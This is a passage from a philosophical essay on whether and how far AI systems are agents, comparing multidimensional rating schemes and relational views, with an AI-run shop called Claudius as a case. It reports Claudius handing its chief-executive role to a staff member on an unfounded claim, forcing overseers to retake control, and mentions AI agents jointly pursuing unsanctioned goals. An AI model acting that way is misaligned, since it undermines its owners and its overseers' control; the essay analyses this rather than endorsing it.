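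A running instance of the model, working through one stretch of text, is a better candidate for the agent in a single negotiation. But it cannot account for a month of trading, because it loses whatever falls outside the context window unless a note preserves it. The persona lasted longer, and kept its name and job when newer models took over. But it was the least stable part of the system on 1 April, when it claimed to be a man in a blazer who would deliver the orders, while the shop's tools and notes stayed the same.

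Any plan that lasted for weeks most plausibly belongs to the whole system, including its notes and tools. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar case about people in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, and argued that the notebook holds some of his beliefs because he always consults it and trusts its contents. By the same criteria, Claudius's note about the meeting with security could be a belief, though a false one. An accurate note that the system never consulted would not be a belief.

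Arbel and colleagues approach the question from law, where someone has to determine which AI caused a harm. Their distinction between thin and thick identity is separate from the one between thin and thick conceptions of agency. Thin identity ties each action by an AI to a responsible human. At Luna's shop this is simple for employment, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff. Thick identity divides AI systems into distinct, lasting units with stable and coherent goals, so that penalties can fall on the right one. This is harder, because goals are not reliably tied to one model, instance or conversation. Parts of a single system may have competing goals, and many copies may share the same goal. In July 2026, for example, large groups of OpenAI's agents pursued unsanctioned goals together.

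Arbel and colleagues want the law to encourage thick identity through the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and make contracts, and its managing system would need a secure digital certificate to act on its behalf. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the managers would have reason to share control only with systems whose goals match their own. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to act as agents with coherent goals.

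Claudius was in a rather similar position, with a business to run and a chief executive above it, and it guarded control of the business badly. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation supported "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir" after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Competition might eventually eliminate companies that make such mistakes, but only if their owners let them fail. Anthropic rescued its shop and rewrote the instructions, so much of Claudius's later coherence came from people outside the system.

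## Rating agency on several dimensions

Claudius found suppliers quickly but could not keep to a decision about discounts for more than a few days. To say whether it was an agent, we have to decide which of these matters more. Some researchers prefer to give each system a profile that rates it separately on several capacities. Similarly, a doctor can record a patient's blood pressure, weight and eyesight without first deciding whether the patient is "healthy".

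### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung rates systems on five dimensions. The first is goal-directedness. A system has a little of it if it seeks out certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance, so that Dennett's intentional stance helps to predict its behavior. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps returning to.

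To get a high value, a system must choose actions by comparing what they would lead to, as AlphaZero does, and not just repeat actions that were rewarded, as Butlin's Atari program does. Psychologists can test for this difference in animals by making a reward unappealing. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the same food later makes it ill away from the lever. When the rat next sees the lever, it will press less if it represents what the lever leads to, but will keep pressing if it is acting from habit.

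Autonomy begins with the ability to start one's own activity, which animals have and televisions lack. Dung says ChatGPT lacks it too, because it waits for a prompt. To score highly, a system must also, like a cat, rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and be able to develop goals that nobody intended it to have.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's help. A language model that only produces text has none, because a person has to act on what it writes. A system has low efficacy if it acts only in a virtual world, or if a person supervises and corrects it. It has high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world without supervision. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy and so have diminished agency, although they score highly on the other dimensions.

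Planning concerns how far ahead a system can organise its decisions. Dung follows Butlin in requiring a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, so following a fixed sequence of steps does not count as planning. Reinforcement learning programs and scrub jays can plan at least a little.

Dung calls the last dimension intentionality, or acting for reasons. Butlin thinks a program that searches ahead with a model already acts for reasons, but Dung counts such a search under goal-directedness. He thinks a system acts for reasons if its beliefs can combine with different desires and respond to new evidence, and if it can consider its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether these conditions are necessary. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition.

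A system with no goal-directedness scores zero on everything, since there is nothing for its independence or its plans to serve. Otherwise, a system can score high on any of the other four dimensions and low on the rest. Dung therefore says that system A has more agency than system B if

Aₖ ≥ Bₖ on every dimension k, and Aₖ > Bₖ on at least one.

This leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If scores on the five dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that system A was ahead of system B on all of them would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that B was ahead on all of them would be the same, so only 1 pair in 16 could be ranked. Real scores are probably correlated, which would make more pairs comparable.

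### A vacuum cleaner and a coding agent

Chai and Railton describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering at random. It starts up periodically to check for dust and turns itself on or off as the amount of dust changes. One can compare it with a language agent for coding, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

Dung does not rate either machine. The scores in the table are a rough application of his definitions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Someone else could reasonably change several of them by a point.

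| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1: returns to cleaning after meeting an obstacle, but follows fixed rules | 2: tries different fixes until a program works and compares options in writing, though the comparison may not determine what it does |
| Autonomy | 2: starts itself and learns the room, but cannot acquire new goals | 1: usually waits for a request, but then works alone and relies heavily on learning |
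| Efficacy | 3: removes dust from a real floor without help | 1: changes files itself, but in a digital environment and often under supervision |
| Planning | 0: any planning of routes is built in | 2: organises many steps towards a distant result, but may lose track between sessions |
| Acting for reasons | 0: updates its map but cannot consider its reasons | 1: revises its diagnosis when a test fails and can criticise its reasons in writing, though these may not be what drives it |

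On these scores, Dung's rule does not rank the coding agent above the vacuum cleaner, because the vacuum cleaner is ahead on autonomy and efficacy. Most people, however, would probably say that the coding agent has more agency.

Both results look a little suspicious. An engineer could give the coding agent a timer that started it every morning, so that it no longer waited for a request. It would be strange if a timer made it much more of an agent. The problem is that Dung's notion of autonomy combines acting without being asked and learning on one's own, which go together in cats but not always in machines.

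Efficacy measures how directly a system acts and is a poor guide to how much it can change. A coding agent could disable a hospital's booking system, whereas the vacuum cleaner can only clean the floor. A separate score for the size of a system's effects would be closer to a measure of power than of agency, since a landslide also has large effects.

### A longer list and a ladder

Chai and Railton's own list has seven capacities:

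1. representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours
2. having goals and using resources to pursue them
3. assigning an expected value to each available behaviour
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
5. planning, and monitoring oneself while carrying out the plan
6. learning from differences between what one expected and what happened
7. doing all of this more or less without outside control

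Their example of a low profile is a sponge larva. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path, but only because the current carried it. They see little reason to deny that the larva and the robot vacuum cleaner are agents of a limited kind.

The first four capacities on this list roughly make up what Dung calls a high level of goal-directedness. If every item counted equally, they would provide four-sevenths of a system's total on Chai and Railton's list but only one-fifth on Dung's. Efficacy, one of Dung's five items, has no separate place on the longer list. So the choice of which capacities to list affects how much each one counts, even before anyone assigns weights.

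Chai and Railton's capacities also depend on each other. A system needs both representations and goals to work out expected values, for example, so some profiles are impossible and the capacities are less independent than the word "dimensions" suggests. Chai and Railton call the capacities a "functional kind", meaning that together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. This is a good reason to group them under one name.

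Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, ranks degrees of agency from high to low. Davidson's narrow notion is at the top and requires beliefs, desires and intentions that arise in the system itself, which Longin thinks no current AI system has. A broad notion, drawn from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, is at the bottom, and Longin argues that all AI systems meet it. He rejects both as complete accounts because neither distinguishes a humanoid robot from software that helps to diagnose disease.

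Longin gets the second result only by reading the conditions loosely. He says an agent must generate its own norms, but counts any program as doing so because someone programmed it to reach a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions and concluded that ChatGPT has no norms of its own. Longin's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the definitions in AI textbooks, which do include almost everything.

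For a middle level, Longin suggests a minimal theory of mind, a way to track what others believe without a concept of belief. Suppose a child watches a woman put a toy in a basket and leave, and someone then moves the toy to a box. If the child has registered where the woman last encountered the toy, the child can expect her to look in the basket. Longin thinks an AI system could reach this level if its designers built it to track others' goals and what those others have encountered. He thinks existing belief-desire-intention programs fall short because they don't attribute goals to what they observe.

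This is an odd requirement for agency, because it concerns understanding other agents. A solitary animal can hunt without ever keeping track of what another creature has seen. A ladder also implies that whatever reaches a higher rung has passed the lower ones. But a language model might predict where the woman will look and still fail the lowest conditions, if they are read as strictly as Barandiaran reads them. A profile, unlike a ladder, can record this combination.

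### Where bodies and lasting commitments fit

Neither Dung nor Chai and Railton list having a body as a dimension. For Dung, motors matter only because they raise a system's efficacy by letting it act on the physical world. Chai and Railton treat embodiment as a feature of some kinds of agency. Their "situated" agents respond to their surroundings but may act through someone else, like smart glasses that monitor the wearer's repair work and adjust their instructions. Embodied agents move things themselves, while "digital agents", such as coding agents, perceive and act only within digital environments. Longin mentions a further possible rung for animal agency, which would require a body, but does not develop it.

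Dung's scheme has no dimension for having a living body that maintains itself. One of his aims is to avoid ruling out agents because of their origin or material. This conflicts with Jaeger's insistence on living matter but not with Barandiaran's requirement of self-maintenance, so Dung could add a sixth dimension for how much is at stake for the system. Without it, a bacterium and a tiny robot that swam towards sugar could have identical profiles, although only the bacterium would starve if it found none.

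Several of Dung's dimensions involve stable commitments. A goal must hold in many kinds of situation, a long plan needs a lasting goal, and beliefs must respond to evidence. But no dimension directly measures whether a belief or goal withstands mere pressure. Claudius pursued profit in some conversations and gave its stock away in others. A single moderate score for goal-directedness would hide this inconsistency, which is one of the most important things to know about Claudius.

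Dung could reply that a system that gives up a belief because someone insists it is wrong is not properly sensitive to evidence, and so should score lower on acting for reasons. That is true, but a system could get the same low score because it never changes its mind or because it can't reflect on its reasons. It would be better to report a range for each dimension, showing how much the score varies with context. This would distinguish a consistently mediocre planner from one that plans very well but fails when interrupted.

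### When someone needs a yes or no

Dung's account does provide a yes-or-no test. If goal-directedness is necessary for the other dimensions, as he argues, a system is an agent if and only if it has at least minimal goal-directedness. This is a thin criterion, and even the thermostat seems to meet it. The conditions that thick conceptions emphasise affect only how much agency a system has once it meets this criterion. Someone who thinks an agent must have a body or lasting beliefs will object that this decides the main question in favour of the thin view, since planning further ahead can't make up for lacking an essential condition.

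Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the account is for, and Dung allows two answers. On a pragmatic reading, the account supplies a useful concept for comparing systems. It replaces the question of what agency really is, so a thick theorist need not disagree. On a metaphysical reading, the account describes the nature of agency, and its usefulness is evidence that it is correct. But that evidence is fairly weak, since cooks find "vegetable" a useful concept even though it corresponds to no botanical kind.

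Dung also assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, partly because an account that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ in agency. A sceptic can keep the same scores for the vacuum cleaner and the coding agent but say that they measure differences in capability rather than agency.

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, think that looking for a sharp threshold is a mistake. They criticise both philosophers who take a normal adult human as the standard and conclude that no artefact can be an agent, and technologists who see no real difference between what people and machines do. Their example of the second view is a joke by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the phrase "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for language models: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." They argue that ordinary intuition is no better guide,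 because companies have an incentive to build products that fool people.

Proponents of rating agency on several dimensions want to study how artefacts affect social life without first settling whether those artefacts are full agents. For example, Google planned an assistant called Duet that would attend meetings for absent users, present their talking points and take notes. If everyone sent one, meetings as people know them might disappear. Anyone trying to predict this would need to know what the assistant can do by itself, such as whether it can answer an objection. Classifying it as an agent or a non-agent would help them much less.

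This is sensible advice for research, but some decisions still need a cutoff. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a rule about AI agents covers a product. The scores in the table add up to 7 for the coding agent and 6 for the vacuum cleaner. If efficacy counts double, the vacuum cleaner scores 9 and the coding agent 8. Adding the scores also treats a step from 0 to 1 as equally important on every dimension, which nothing in Dung's account supports.

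Dung's discussion of ethics suggests how to weight the dimensions, though he gives no universal weights. If the worry is that an AI system might seize power, he thinks goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all matter, while the relevance of acting for reasons is unclear. Some philosophers think agency can give a being moral status. In judging that status, the being's ability to reflect on and endorse its interests may matter most. A regulator can also set a separate minimum for each relevant dimension instead of adding up scores, much as drivers must meet an eyesight standard however quick their reactions are.

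The person making the decision therefore sets the weights and should be able to justify them by the decision's purpose. This is a reasonable answer for regulators, but it means that a coding agent could count as an agent under a safety rule and not count when the question is whether it has interests. It is then unclear why one word should cover both. The best reply is Chai and Railton's idea of a functional kind, on which the capacities would belong together because each makes the others more useful. How well this works for machines is an empirical question, and the uneven scores of the vacuum cleaner and the coding agent give some reason to doubt it.

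### Agency as a relation

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would reject the whole table. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another and that it makes no sense without accountability. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". She wanted researchers to study how different societies assign it. Grammar can help with this, because some languages mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell".

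Timaite and Castelle use a framework from Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame for what one does, and having rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s, including Russell and Norvig's and Wooldridge and Jennings's. All six included control and the design of behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

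They suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame the system for a failure, regard it as answerable for its actions, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think at least some of these questions sound absurd, and conclude that there is little agency in current AI research, although many systems are called "agents". They also fear "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their products. They criticise Symons and Abumusab's account, which allows for context and degrees, for still treating agency as something an individual system has.

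The relational view explains why people can disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent without either side having overlooked anything about its internal workings. In one experiment, some participants treated ChatGPT as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle go further and say that language models are agents for researchers who study deception in them, because those researchers already treat the models as answerable for what they write.

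But making accountability essential seems to exclude too much. An octopus hunting alone acts, though nobody holds it accountable or expects a gift from it. Timaite and Castelle could reply that people still treat the octopus as an agent when they describe it as hunting. But this reply makes the octopus's agency depend on someone describing it, and the octopus presumably hunted the same way before any human saw it.

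Their own argument also relies on facts about individual systems. They say blaming a current AI model would be strange or pointless because it stops learning after training. If so, whether it makes sense to hold something accountable depends partly on what it can do, which is what a profile records. Flexibility, one of the two sides of agency in their framework, also looks much like a list of capacities. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, since a profile could describe a system's flexibility without claiming to settle who should answer for what it does.

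Agency washing is a risk whether or not one accepts the relational view, because a company can remain liable for a product that is an agent, as an employer can for an employee. Chai and Railton expect responsibility to rest with producers or users in the near term. For more autonomous systems, they suggest treating AI agents like corporations, which can legally be fined or broken up even though they have no unified mind. They think penalties such as reduced access to resources could also teach an AI agent to behave differently, but this assumes the continued learning that Timaite and Castelle find missing.

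Timaite and Castelle prefer what sociologists call the social licensing of agency, in which a community decides what a system may do and who answers for it. They point to California, which has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. Such a licence can settle who pays when a car hits someone, but not whether the car's software was acting when it turned the wheel. The officials who issue the licence also still need to know how well the software drives.
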